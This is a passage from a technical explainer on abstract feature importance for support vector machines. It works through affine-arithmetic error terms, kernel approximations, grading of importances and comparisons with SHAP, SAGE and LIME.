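$$-0.5(-0.5\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) + 0.5(0.5\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2) = 0.5\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$$

The importances are 0.5 and 1, so the second feature is twice as important as the first. They equal the absolute values of the weights in $0.5x_1 - x_2$. The error term is zero because the calculation has no nonlinear steps. Intervals would also have given the correct range here, $[-1.5, 1.5]$, but not how much each feature contributes to it.

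The AFIs match the weights exactly only because each range has a half-width of 1. In general, the AFI of a feature in a linear SVM is the size of its weight times the half-width of its range, so it doesn't depend on the feature's units. If income runs from 0 to 200,000 dollars, a weight of 0.00002 per dollar gives an AFI of 0.00002 × 100,000 = 2, and measuring income in thousands of dollars also gives 0.02 × 100 = 2. However, the AFI depends on the choice of range. Extending the income range to two million dollars to include one very rich applicant raises the AFI to 20.

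For a linear SVM, twice a feature's AFI is also the largest change in the score that the feature can cause by itself within the region. Raskutti and colleagues use this quantity, $R_j$, in their strict definition of global importance. However, a suppressor variable can get a large AFI, just as it can get a large weight.

### Nonlinear kernels and the pseudo-primal form

A linear SVM's score can be written with one weight per feature, $w \cdot x - b$, which is its primal form, or as a sum over support vectors, which is its dual form. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel generally has only the dual form in terms of the original features. Pal and colleagues call the RAF for a nonlinear SVM's score a "pseudo-primal form" because it also has one coefficient per feature, but it gives only bounds on the score, not its exact value.

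Suppose the score's RAF is $1 + \epsilon_1 + 1.5\epsilon_2 + 0.5\epsilon_r$. If the first feature is at the top of its range and the second is at the bottom, the constant and the feature terms add up to $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The error term can raise or lower the score by up to 0.5, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A primal form would give a single number for any input, while the RAF applies only to the region used to compute it. A different region requires another run and usually gives different coefficients.

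Soundness guarantees that the RAF as a whole covers the score, but an individual coefficient may still misstate its feature's effect, because part of that effect may be in the error term, which AFI discards. Pal and colleagues accept that the accuracy of AFI for nonlinear SVMs depends on the precision of the RAF calculation, and expect better approximations to improve it.

A later verifier, SDVer, matched SAVer's results for linear kernels and proved more inputs robust for nonlinear ones, according to *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023). The paper attributes the difference to the precision SAVer loses in nonlinear operations. But SDVer solves an optimisation problem instead of computing a RAF, so its greater precision doesn't directly give AFI better coefficients.

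### Feature grades

AFI values grow with the size of the region, and a long list of them is hard to read. Pal and colleagues therefore convert them into whole-number grades. They subtract the mean $\mu$ of all the AFI values, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and round up. They then add a constant to shift the results into a convenient range, and replace anything beyond the ends of that range with the nearest end. With a shift of 6 and a range from 3 to 10, the formula is

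$$\text{grade}_i = \max\Big(3,\ \min\Big(10,\ \Big\lceil \frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} \Big\rceil + 6\Big)\Big)$$

where $a_i$ now means the absolute value. In their example, ten features have AFI values of 1, 6, 2, 5, 6, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 5.1 and the standard deviation is 2.85.

| AFI value | Standard deviations from the mean | Rounded up | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.44 | −1 | 5 |
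| 2 | −1.09 | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1.37 | 2 | 8 |

The features with values 1 and 2 get the same grade, although one has twice the effect of the other. Pal and colleagues present this as an advantage, since both have little influence. Rounding also gives the values 7 and 8 different grades while 6 and 7 share one, although the gaps are equal. Any feature more than three standard deviations above the mean gets a 10, however far above it is.

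A grade also depends on the other features. Suppose the SVM had ten more features, all with an AFI of zero. The mean would fall to 2.55 and the standard deviation would rise to about 3.27. Eight of the original ten features would move up a grade, though their effect on the score would not change, and the features with values from 6 to 9 would all get an 8. The ten useless features would each get a 6, the same as the features with values 1 and 2. Yet Pal and colleagues say a rounded value near zero, which is a grade of about 6, indicates moderate influence.

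Multiplying every AFI value by ten leaves the grades unchanged, so grades from different SVMs don't show which one is more sensitive to its inputs. The raw values are better for that, provided the regions are the same. Pal and colleagues use grades to compare AFI with PFI and LIME, which produce numbers on different scales, so rounding also affects those comparisons.

### Does AFI need the classifier's output?

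Pal and colleagues state that AFI requires neither the true labels nor the SVM's actual output, because it analyzes the calculation and not how the result is used to assign a label. This is correct if "output" means the label, since AFI never compares the score with zero and doesn't need predictions for any particular inputs.

It does depend on the score, though, because the RAF encloses the score over the region. For a linear SVM, the RAF is the exact formula for the score. SAVer uses the range of the same RAF to determine which labels are possible.

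Because AFI is computed from the score before it is converted to a label, it can give high importance to features that never affect a decision. If the bias in the two-feature example is −2 instead of 0, the score becomes $0.5x_1 - x_2 + 2$. This score is between 0.5 and 3.5 over the whole input space, so every input gets a positive label. Neither feature can change the label, so PFI would be zero for both. The AFI values are still 0.5 and 1, because the bias affects only the constant $a_0$.

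The claim that AFI doesn't depend on a dataset also needs qualifying, because the calculation uses the support vectors, which are training points. An SVM trained on different people would have different support vectors and weights, and usually different AFI values. The feature ranges often come from data as well, such as when software rescales each feature so that its lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest 1.

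## What errors arise when nonlinear steps are approximated?

SAVer replaces each product or exponential with a linear approximation and enlarges the RAF's error term to cover the difference. Because of these approximations, the coefficients that AFI uses as importances can differ greatly from the features' real effects.

### Multiplication

Take two RAFs with constants $a_0$ and $b_0$, coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$, and no error terms yet. Their product is

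$$a_0b_0 + \sum_i (a_0b_i + b_0a_i)\,\epsilon_i + Q, \qquad Q = \Big(\sum_i a_i\epsilon_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i\epsilon_i\Big)$$

The constant and the multiples of single noise symbols go straight into the new RAF. The remainder $Q$ contains terms such as $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_1^2$, which a RAF can't hold. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella find the lowest and highest values of $Q$, add their midpoint to the constant, and put half the distance between them into the error term. Error terms $a_r$ and $b_r$ that the factors already have also count towards the range of $Q$, so the full rule is

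$$a_0b_0 + \frac{Q_{\max}+Q_{\min}}{2} + \sum_i (a_0b_i + b_0a_i)\,\epsilon_i + \Big(|a_0|b_r + |b_0|a_r + \frac{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}{2}\Big)\epsilon_r$$

Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply $30 - 4\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$ by $20 + 3\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_3$. The linear part is $600 + 10\epsilon_1 + 40\epsilon_2 + 30\epsilon_3$, and the remainder is $(-4\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2)(3\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_3)$. The remainder's two factors are at most 6 and 4 in magnitude, so a quick estimate gives an error term of 24. The remainder can fall to −24 but never rises above about 2.1, because $\epsilon_1$ has opposite signs in the two factors. SAVer's rule would lower the constant to about 589 and reduce the error term to about 13.

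Finding the exact range of $Q$ could be slow with many features. SAVer uses an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number of noise symbols, from *A new algorithm for Chebyshev minimum-error multiplication of reduced affine forms* (Skalna and Hladík, 2017). The algorithm gives the smallest possible error term for the coefficients in the rule above, but it doesn't look for better coefficients. In the example, the coefficients are 10, 40 and 30 with either estimate of the remainder.

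### AFI and the slope of the score

When a RAF is squared, the coefficient of $\epsilon_i$ becomes $2a_0a_i$. The remainder is a square, so it lies between 0 and $S^2$, where $S$ is the sum of the $|a_i|$. Half of $S^2$ is added to the constant and half to the error term.

This is enough to work out AFI for any SVM with the kernel $(x \cdot z + c)^2$. Let feature $j$ have a range with midpoint $m_j$ and half-width $h_j$, so that its RAF is $m_j + h_j\epsilon_j$. For support vector $x_i$, whose $j$th feature is $x_{ij}$, the quantity inside the square is

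$$(x_i \cdot m + c) + \sum_j x_{ij}h_j\,\epsilon_j$$

Squaring it, applying the weights and labels, and adding up the support vectors gives this coefficient for $\epsilon_j$:

$$h_j \sum_i 2\,w_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot m + c)\,x_{ij} = h_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}(m)$$

The sum on the left is the derivative of the score at $m$, the centre of the region. So for a degree-2 kernel, AFI is the absolute value of this derivative times half the width of the feature's range. This holds even for global AFI, which therefore depends on the derivatives at a single input.

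The slopes of a quadratic score change at a constant rate, so the slope at the centre of the region is also the average slope over the region. This makes the centre a less arbitrary choice. Equivalently, a feature's AFI is half the net change in the score as the feature crosses its range, with the other features held at their midpoints. But if the score falls and then rises by the same amount, the net change is zero, so the AFI is zero too.

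For higher degrees, the slope no longer determines the coefficients exactly. SAVer computes a cube by squaring the RAF and then multiplying the result by the original RAF. Squaring adds $S^2/2$ to the constant term, so the coefficient of $\epsilon_i$ in the cube is $(3a_0^2 + S^2/2)\,a_i$, whereas the slope alone would give $3a_0^2a_i$.

### The exponential

For an RBF kernel, SAVer computes the squared distance using the multiplication rule. It replaces the exponential with a linear Chebyshev approximation, the straight line that minimizes the largest error over the exponent's range.

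Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give formulas for such lines. If the exponent $t$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, the line has the slope of the chord joining the two ends of the curve, and runs midway between that chord and the parallel tangent below it. The slope and the largest error are

$$p = \frac{e^u - e^l}{u - l}, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^l + p(\ln p - l) - p\big)$$

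Every coefficient of the exponent's RAF is multiplied by $p$. The new error term is $p$ times the old one, plus $\Delta$.

For exponents between −2 and 0, the line is about $0.90 + 0.43t$, with an error of at most 0.10, while the curve's slope rises from 0.14 to 1. For exponents between −10 and 0, the line's slope is 0.10 and the maximum error grows to 0.33. The approximation then allows similarities as low as −0.67, although an exponential is always positive.

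With an RBF kernel, support vector $i$ adds $-2\gamma\,w_i y_i\,p_i\,(m_j - x_{ij})\,h_j$ to the coefficient of feature $j$, where $p_i$ is the chord slope for that support vector. In a small region, $p_i$ is close to the kernel's value at the centre, so AFI is close to the slope times the half-width. In a large region, AFI can differ a lot from that product.

The coefficients also depend on the choice of line. Rump and Kashiwagi describe an alternative called Min-Range, which gives the exact range of the result instead of the smallest error. For exponents between −2 and 0, its slope is 0.14 instead of 0.43, so the support vector would contribute less than a third as much to every coefficient. The contributions of other support vectors would shrink by different factors, which could change the order of the features. A tighter range for the score therefore doesn't guarantee better coefficients.

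### False uncertainty

Pal and colleagues also give their two-feature SVM a quadratic kernel, $(x \cdot v + 1)^2$. The support vectors, labels and weights stay the same. Let $u = 0.5x_1 - x_2$, which was the score with the linear kernel. The new score is

$$0.5(1 + u)^2 - 0.5(1 - u)^2 = 2u = x_1 - 2x_2$$

The two $u^2$ terms cancel, so the score is exactly linear. It ranges from −3 to 3 when both features range over $[-1, 1]$.

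SAVer's rules don't detect the cancellation. Since $u$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, $u^2$ lies between 0 and 2.25, and each square gets an error term of 1.125. The weights halve both error terms, and adding them gives

$$\epsilon_1 - 2\epsilon_2 + 1.125\,\epsilon_r$$

Pal and colleagues give an error term of 1 instead of 1.125, apparently because they assumed that $\epsilon_1^2$ and $\epsilon_2^2$ always equal 1, when they can be anything from 0 to 1. With either value, the term accounts for an error that doesn't exist.

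The importances, 1 and 2, are exactly right here, but the RAF's range of −4.125 to 4.125 is too wide. If the bias were −3.5, the score would be $x_1 - 2x_2 + 3.5$, which is always at least 0.5. The RAF's lower bound would be −0.625, so a verifier relying on it couldn't prove that the label is always positive.

The shared error terms add up even when SAVer subtracts one RAF from another. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) defines a similar shared symbol. Its negation rule deliberately leaves the sign of the error term unchanged, so subtracting a form from itself doubles that term.

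This is an easy rule to get wrong. Ranzato and Zanella evaluate the following function with both features in $[-1, 1]$:

$$(1 + 2x_1 - x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(2 + x_1 + x_2)^2$$

The two parts have error terms of 4.5 and 0.5. The paper subtracts them to get 4, and reports a range of −6 to 14. But at (1, −1) the function equals $16 - 1 = 15$, which is outside that range. Adding the error terms gives 5 and a range of −7 to 15, which includes that value. The mistake is in a worked example, so it may not be in the software.

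### An error term larger than the importances

Ranzato and Zanella introduce their method with an SVM that has four support vectors, (8, 7), (10, −4), (8, 1) and (9, −5), and the kernel $(x \cdot v)^2$. The region is centred on the point (5, 1), and each feature can move by 1 in either direction. The paper gives this RAF for the score:

$$1.635 - 0.681\,\epsilon_1 + 0.001\,\epsilon_2 + 0.753\,\epsilon_r$$

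The classifier's output ranges from 0.200 to 3.070 over the region, which would prove that every input there gets the positive label. Interval bounds give a range of −9.2 to 12.7, which can't prove this because it includes negative values.

As a measure of importance, the RAF is less impressive. The error term is larger than either coefficient, and the second feature seems to have almost no effect. Expanding the four squares with the weights in the paper shows what the error term stands for. To within rounding, the true score is

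$$1.63 - 0.68\,\epsilon_1 + 0.001\,\epsilon_2 - 0.065\,\epsilon_1^2 - 0.028\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2 + 0.069\,\epsilon_2^2$$

The last three terms together never change the score by more than about 0.07. The error term is more than ten times that size because a RAF adds up the sizes of the squares' remainders. These remainders mostly cancel in the true score because two of the squares are added and two are subtracted.

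The second feature's importance is also misleading. With the first feature at its midpoint, moving $x_2$ from its midpoint to either end of its range raises the score by about 0.07, but AFI is only 0.001 for this feature. Moving the first feature in the same way, with $x_2$ at its midpoint, changes the score by 0.62 or 0.75, depending on the end. That is about ten times the effect of the second feature, whereas AFI rates the first feature as 650 times as important.

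The printed error term is itself too small. For the support vector (8, 1), the quantity to square is $41 + 8\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, and the paper gives the result as

$$1746 + 656\,\epsilon_1 + 82\,\epsilon_2 + 16\,\epsilon_r$$

The constant is $41^2 + 8^2 + 1^2$, which again seems to treat the squared noise symbols as always equal to 1. At the centre of the region, both symbols are zero and the true square is $41^2 = 1681$, but the printed form allows only values from 1730 to 1762 there. The paper's own multiplication rule gives a constant of 1721.5 and an error term of 40.5, a range that includes 1681.

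Recomputing all four squares this way gives

$$1.69 - 0.68\,\epsilon_1 + 0.001\,\epsilon_2 + 0.88\,\epsilon_r$$

The range is now about 0.13 to 3.25. The label is still provably positive and the importances are unchanged, but the error term exceeds them by more than the paper suggests.

### Lost interactions

The simplest case in which AFI fails completely is a score of $x_1x_2$, with both features in $[-1, 1]$. An SVM with the kernel $(x \cdot v)^2$ can compute it from two support vectors, (1, 1) with label +1 and (1, −1) with label −1, each with a weight of 0.25:

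$$0.25(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 0.25(x_1 - x_2)^2 = x_1x_2$$

The RAF for this score is just $\epsilon_r$, so both features get zero importance. Yet the score is 1 at (1, 1), and changing either feature to −1 changes the score to −1 and flips the label.

The information is missing because a linear function can't express it, so neither better bounds nor a better choice of line would help. The RAF's range of −1 to 1 is already exact. The product is 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at the other two. Any linear function has the same average over both pairs of opposite corners, because each average equals its value at the centre. It must be wrong by at least 1 at some corner, and a constant zero does no worse.

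Many SVMs have the same problem. With a degree-2 kernel and no constant, the coefficient of every feature contains the factor $x_i \cdot m$, where $m$ is the centre of the region. If $m = 0$, every feature gets an importance of zero, whatever the support vectors are. This happens to global AFI when the features are scaled to run from −1 to 1. Scaling them from 0 to 1 puts the centre at 0.5 and avoids this, although an SVM trained on the rescaled data would generally be a different classifier.

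Adding a constant $c$ to the kernel helps only partly. For a region centred at zero, the coefficient of feature $j$ becomes

$$2c\,h_j \sum_i w_i y_i\, x_{ij}$$

Apart from the factor $2c$, these importances are the same as those from a linear SVM with the same support vectors and weights. They come entirely from the linear part of the score, so the squared and interaction terms contribute nothing.

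A single feature can disappear in the same way when its effect is symmetric about the centre, as in Pal and colleagues' example with a parabolic boundary. With an RBF kernel, a support vector at the centre of the region also adds nothing to any coefficient, even though its similarity to the input falls as the input moves away from the centre in any direction.

### Wide regions and steep kernels

All these errors grow with the size of the region. Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that the error of a good linear approximation to a smooth function shrinks with the square of the region's width, while the linear part shrinks only in proportion to the width. In the example with four support vectors, multiplying both half-widths by $h$ gives an importance of $0.68h$ for the first feature and an error term of $0.88h^2$.

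| Half-width of each range | Importance of first feature | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 22 |

Global AFI uses the widest region, so its linear approximation is usually the least accurate. A local AFI over a small region around one input is much closer to the true effects, but only near that input.

Higher polynomial degrees need more multiplications, and each multiplies the errors from the previous one. A larger $\gamma$ in an RBF kernel widens the range of the exponent, so a straight line fits the exponential less well. Each additional support vector also adds error.

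Results from Pal and colleagues show how much precision approximation can lose. In their test with changes of up to 5%, SAVer proved the label stable for only 0.5% of the people in the Adult test set when the SVM had a degree-3 polynomial kernel, and intervals proved it for none. On the German credit data, SAVer proved it for 78.5% with a degree-6 kernel, so the result doesn't depend on degree alone. The German SVM had only 800 training examples, against about 30,000 for Adult, which probably left it with fewer support vectors and fewer errors to add up.

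Pal and colleagues also searched for counterexamples, similar people who get different labels, this time allowing gender to differ too. For the Adult polynomial SVM, SAVer proved that the label is stable for 0.03% of people, and the search found no counterexample for 89.5%, so the true share could be anywhere between the two. On the German data, the RBF SVM's share could be anywhere from 0% to 84%. They attribute such wide gaps mostly to imprecise approximation. The RBF SVMs for the other two datasets had a smaller $\gamma$, and their gaps were under four percentage points.

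### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to split the region into smaller ones and run the calculation on each. For the score $x_1x_2$, cutting both ranges in half gives four squares. On the square where both features run from 0 to 1, the RAF is

$$0.25 + 0.25\,\epsilon_1 + 0.25\,\epsilon_2 + 0.25\,\epsilon_r$$

Both features now have a nonzero importance. The other three squares give coefficients with the same absolute values but different signs, so averaging the signed coefficients would make both importances zero again. Splitting therefore needs a rule for combining the coefficients from each piece, such as averaging their absolute values.

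Halving every range cuts the remainders of a quadratic kernel to a quarter, but it produces $2^d$ pieces for $d$ features, or over a million for 20 features. Splitting only the features that matter most produces fewer pieces. Pal and colleagues do this in their counterexample search by repeatedly halving the range of the feature with the highest AFI. This doesn't work well if AFI fails to identify the important features, and for $x_1x_2$ it gives no guidance. Splitting down to about 3% of the original region hardly changed their results. They found substantially more counterexamples only at 0.1%, which takes about ten halvings and can produce a thousand pieces for each person.

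Another option is to return to a separate error symbol for every approximation and accept the slower calculation. Separate symbols help when one approximated quantity affects the result by several routes, since its errors can then cancel. This happens in neural networks, where one neuron's output feeds many others. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a new symbol for each neuron it approximates.

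In an SVM, however, each similarity enters the score only once. Separate symbols wouldn't help with the two-feature SVM above, because the two squares would get different symbols and their errors would still add up to 1.125. Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that information is lost because the error is a function of the original noise symbols, but the new symbol represents it as independent of them.

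For a polynomial kernel, expanding the squares first reduces the error, because all the support vectors then share terms such as $\epsilon_1^2$ and $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$. Polynomial zonotopes keep such products as separate terms. The two-feature SVM then has no error term, and $x_1x_2$ becomes exactly $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$. In the example with four support vectors, adding up the ranges of the three quadratic terms gives an error of about 0.09 instead of 0.88.

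With 100 features, keeping all terms up to degree two means tracking thousands of them, and going up to degree three means tracking hundreds of thousands. Finding the exact range of a general quadratic over many features is also computationally hard, although looser bounds are easy to get. An RBF kernel has no finite polynomial expansion, so it would still need an error term. AFI would also need a new definition that specifies how to divide a coefficient on $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ between the two features it belongs to.

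Some improvements that take less computation tighten the range of the score without necessarily changing the importances. Rump and Kashiwagi point out that a simple multiplication rule gives a range of −1 to 9 for the square of a number between 1 and 3, while an interval gives the correct range of 1 to 9. Their software carries an interval alongside each affine form and uses whichever bounds are tighter. SAVer also combines RAFs with intervals, but only at the end of the calculation, too late to affect the coefficients. Combining them at every step could improve AFI for RBF kernels. For example, a squared distance is never negative, so an interval could rule out positive exponents before SAVer approximates the exponential with a line.

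Athavale and colleagues follow two inputs through a network together and track the difference between them. This gives tighter bounds than computing a range for each separately and subtracting, because errors common to both runs can cancel. The method might suit feature importance well, since a feature's effect is the difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in that feature.

The cheapest remedy is to report the error term next to the importances. SAVer has already computed it, and it shows when the ranking might be wrong. Moving feature $i$ from the bottom to the top of its range changes the linear part of the score by $2|a_i|$, and the errors at the two ends can alter this by at most $2a_r$. Feature $i$ therefore certainly has a larger maximum effect than feature $j$ if

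$$|a_i| - |a_j| > 2a_r$$

This test is cautious. The two-feature SVM with the quadratic kernel ranks its features correctly but fails the test, because the difference between the importances (2 − 1) is less than the threshold of 2.25. The example with four support vectors also fails over the original region, but passes when the ranges are a tenth as wide, because the difference is then about 0.068 and the threshold is 0.018.

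## How do global and local importance differ?

In AFI, global and local importance differ only in the region given to SAVer, which is the whole input space for global importance and a box around one input for local importance. Pal and colleagues scale numerical features to run from 0 to 1. For local importance, they let each one vary by up to a fixed amount, such as 0.1, above or below its value in the input.

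For a linear SVM, the choice of region usually doesn't change the ranking. Each AFI value is proportional to the width of the feature's range, so making every range ten times narrower divides every importance by ten. For the score $0.5x_1 - x_2$, the importances fall from 0.5 and 1 over the whole input space to 0.05 and 0.1 in any box with a half-width of 0.1.

The ranking can change if some ranges shrink more than others, which happens at the edge of the input space. A feature with a value of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 can only increase, so a box that allows changes of 0.1 gives it a range from 0 to 0.1. This range is half as wide as it would be in the middle of the scale, and the feature's AFI is also half as large, even though the SVM treats the feature the same way everywhere.

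### Changing the score and changing the label

*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the feature with the larger weight can't change the label. The score is $-0.8x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.05$, and both features run from 0 to 1. Global AFI is 0.4 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and their ratio is the same in any small box away from the edges.

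The input (0.0526, 0.3) has a score of about 0.608 and a positive label. Lowering the second feature to 0 reduces the score to 0.008, which is still positive, and raising it increases the score, so no value of the second feature changes the label. Raising the first feature to 1 lowers the score to −0.15 and makes the label negative.

The label depends on how far the score is from zero and how far each feature can move, and AFI takes neither into account. The second feature would need to fall by 0.304 to bring the score to zero, but it can only fall by 0.3. The first would need to rise by 0.76 and can rise by 0.95.

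Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude that only the first feature determines this prediction, but the second also matters a great deal if both can change. When the second feature is 0, raising the first from 0.0526 to 0.063 is enough to change the label. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is mostly to the second feature, which falls by 0.26 while the first rises by only 0.10.

### An effect that cancels out

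With a nonlinear kernel, a feature can have zero global importance and substantial local importance. Pal and colleagues describe an SVM with the kernel $(x \cdot z + 1)^2$ and three support vectors, whose score simplifies to

$$s(x) = 2x_1^2 + 2(2+\sqrt{2})\,x_2 + 1$$

If both features range from −1 to 1, SAVer's rules produce the RAF $4 + 6.83\,\epsilon_2 + 5\,\epsilon_r$. Global AFI is therefore 6.83 for $x_2$ but 0 for $x_1$, because the score's slope along $x_1$ is zero at the centre of the region.

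Yet changing $x_1$ alone can change the label whenever $x_2$ is between about −0.44 and −0.15, which covers about 15% of the input space. For example, at $x_2 = -0.2$ the score is about $2x_1^2 - 0.37$, which is negative when $x_1$ is between −0.43 and 0.43 and positive outside that range.

Local AFI does detect $x_1$. In a box with a half-width of 0.5 centred at $x_1 = 0.5$, the slope at the centre is 2, so the AFI of $x_1$ is 1. At $x_1 = -0.5$ the slope is −2 and the AFI is again 1. The AFI of $x_2$ is 3.41 in both boxes. (For a box centred at (0.5, −0.5), Pal and colleagues print 0.5 and 2.41, which don't match these slopes. Their example uses only the signs, which are correct.)

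The two boxes together cover the whole range of $x_1$, but averaging their importances doesn't give the global values. The averages are 1 and 3.41, while the global values are 0 and 6.83. Doubling the averages, because each box is half as wide as the full range, gives 2 and 6.83, so only the second value matches.

As $x_1$ goes from −1 to 1, the score falls by 2 and then rises by 2. The measures differ in how they count this movement:

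| What is counted | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Net change across the range (twice the global AFI) | 0 | 13.7 |
| Largest difference between any two values | 2 | 13.7 |
| Total movement, up and down (from averaged local AFI) | 4 | 13.7 |

The middle row shows the strict measure $R_j$ of Raskutti and colleagues. All three measures agree on $x_2$ because the score always rises as $x_2$ increases.

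The zero for $x_1$ can also make the search miss counterexamples. Pal and colleagues consider a region where $x_1$ covers its full range and $x_2$ runs from −0.29 to 0. The label is positive at all four corners but negative at (0, −0.29), in the middle of the bottom edge. Their second cut divides the region at $x_1 = 0$, which makes this point a corner, so the search finds it. However, their stated rule is to cut the feature with the highest AFI, which is always $x_2$ because the AFI of $x_1$ stays at zero. A search that strictly followed this rule would never find a counterexample here.

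### Which inputs count?

A single run over the whole input space includes every combination of values within the feature ranges, even impossible ones. Software usually represents a category such as colour with one feature per possible value, setting one to 1 and the rest to 0. With features for red, green and blue, the input space also includes (1, 1, 0), which would be red and green at once, and (0.4, 0.8, 0), which doesn't represent any colour category.

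Pal and colleagues extended SAVer with a symbolic description that allows only valid codes. For the RBF SVM trained on the Adult data, this let SAVer prove that changing gender leaves the label the same for 97.9% of people, up from 42.4%. The description still allows impossible combinations of separate features, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Averaging local values over a dataset gives each input equal weight, so common kinds of input influence the result most. Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2020), in *A Weighted Solution to SVM Actionability and Interpretability*, averaged local values for SVMs that predict the risk of atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, using data on 1,419 middle-aged men. For each patient whom the SVM correctly classified as at risk, they searched for the smallest change in ten features that would move him to the no-risk side. They then averaged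 the size of the change in each feature. For an RBF SVM, tobacco consumption had the largest average change at 0.199, followed by cholesterol at 0.075, and alcohol had the smallest at 0.029.

These averages measure the changes needed to flip the label, and they describe only people at risk. The ranking might be different for healthy men near the boundary. With a linear SVM, the shortest path to the boundary always runs in the direction of the weight vector, so every patient would get the same ranking unless a feature reached the end of its range.

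An average of local values can also be zero for a feature that the model uses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show this with data that lie on a ring. Three inputs are enough for a smaller example. Suppose a dataset contains (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers, and the score is $x_1(1 - 6x_2)$. The first two inputs differ only in $x_1$ and have scores of −1 and 1. SHAP averages two calculations for $x_1$:

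- Adding $x_1$ first changes the average output by $-x_1$, because the mean of $x_2$ is 1/3.
- Adding it second changes the output by $x_1(1 - 6x_2)$.

The average of the two is $-3x_1x_2$, which is zero for all three inputs. SHAP gives $x_1$ no importance because its calculation includes inputs that never occur in the data, such as (1, 1), where the score moves in the opposite direction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling every column independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. In the example, shuffling produces inputs such as (1, 1), where the SHAP value of $x_1$ is −3. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination shuffling can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. The guarantee therefore requires including impossible inputs. Local AFI would detect $x_1$ without shuffling if the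 boxes were small, because the slope is 1 at both (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

SAGE, the performance-based measure by Covert and colleagues, needs the true labels as well as the inputs. For a set of features $S$, it calculates how much the model's average loss falls when the model has access to those features:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[\ell(\mathrm{E}[f(X)],\, Y)\big] - \mathrm{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),\, Y)\big]$$

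Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature's SAGE value is its average contribution to $v$ over all orders of adding the features. Computing SHAP for the loss on each example and averaging over the data, this time keeping the signs, gives the same value. A feature that makes some predictions better and others worse can therefore have a SAGE value near zero.

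SAGE can include impossible inputs, depending on how it fills in the unknown features. By definition, it uses only values that occur together with the known ones. Suppose two features are always equal and a perfect model uses only the first. Knowing either feature reveals the model's output, so each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores the second. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the unknown values independently of the known ones, because the correct conditional distribution is hard to estimate. This creates impossible combinations, but it also gives the first feature all the credit.

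### Between one input and the whole space

A method that explains one prediction may still depend on the model's behaviour far away. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that switches between two formulas depending on the sign of $x_6$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

When $x_6$ is negative, a change in $x_3$ has no effect. But SHAP adds $x_3$ before $x_6$ in half of the possible orders, and in those it averages over both formulas. If the features are independent and $x_6$ is positive half the time, the SHAP value of $x_3$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}a_3(x_3 - \mathrm{E}[x_3])$, a quarter of what it would be if the second formula applied everywhere. This value is reasonable as part of an explanation of why the output differs from the average, but misleading about what would happen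 if $x_3$ changed.

Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the input space into regions where the same features matter, and computing a global measure within each. They retrain the model without each feature in turn and record how much worse the prediction for each example becomes. They then group examples with similar results and average the results within each group. Their method requires true labels and one extra model per feature. With AFI, the user must choose the regions. In the parabola example, cutting the space at $x_1 = 0$ would be enough to reveal the importance of $x_1$.

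### How local is LIME?

Pal and colleagues compared AFI with LIME on nine SVMs, with three kernels for each of three datasets. The datasets were Adult, the German credit data and Compas, which is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They took 200 test inputs, converted both measures to grades, and averaged the Euclidean distance between the two sets of grades. The columns show how far each feature could move in the local AFI calculation.

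| SVM | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Global AFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 2.42 | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Adult, RBF | 2.04 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Adult, polynomial | 2.98 | 2.67 | 2.58 | 1.01 |
| Compas, linear | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Compas, RBF | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Compas, polynomial | 3.05 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 3.16 |
| German, linear | 2.62 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| German, RBF | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.89 |
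| German, polynomial | 5.31 | 5.41 | 5.45 | 5.53 |

For seven of the nine SVMs, LIME's grades were at least as close to global AFI as to any local version, though the difference was often tiny. The exceptions were the polynomial SVMs for Compas and German, where global AFI was the furthest from LIME.

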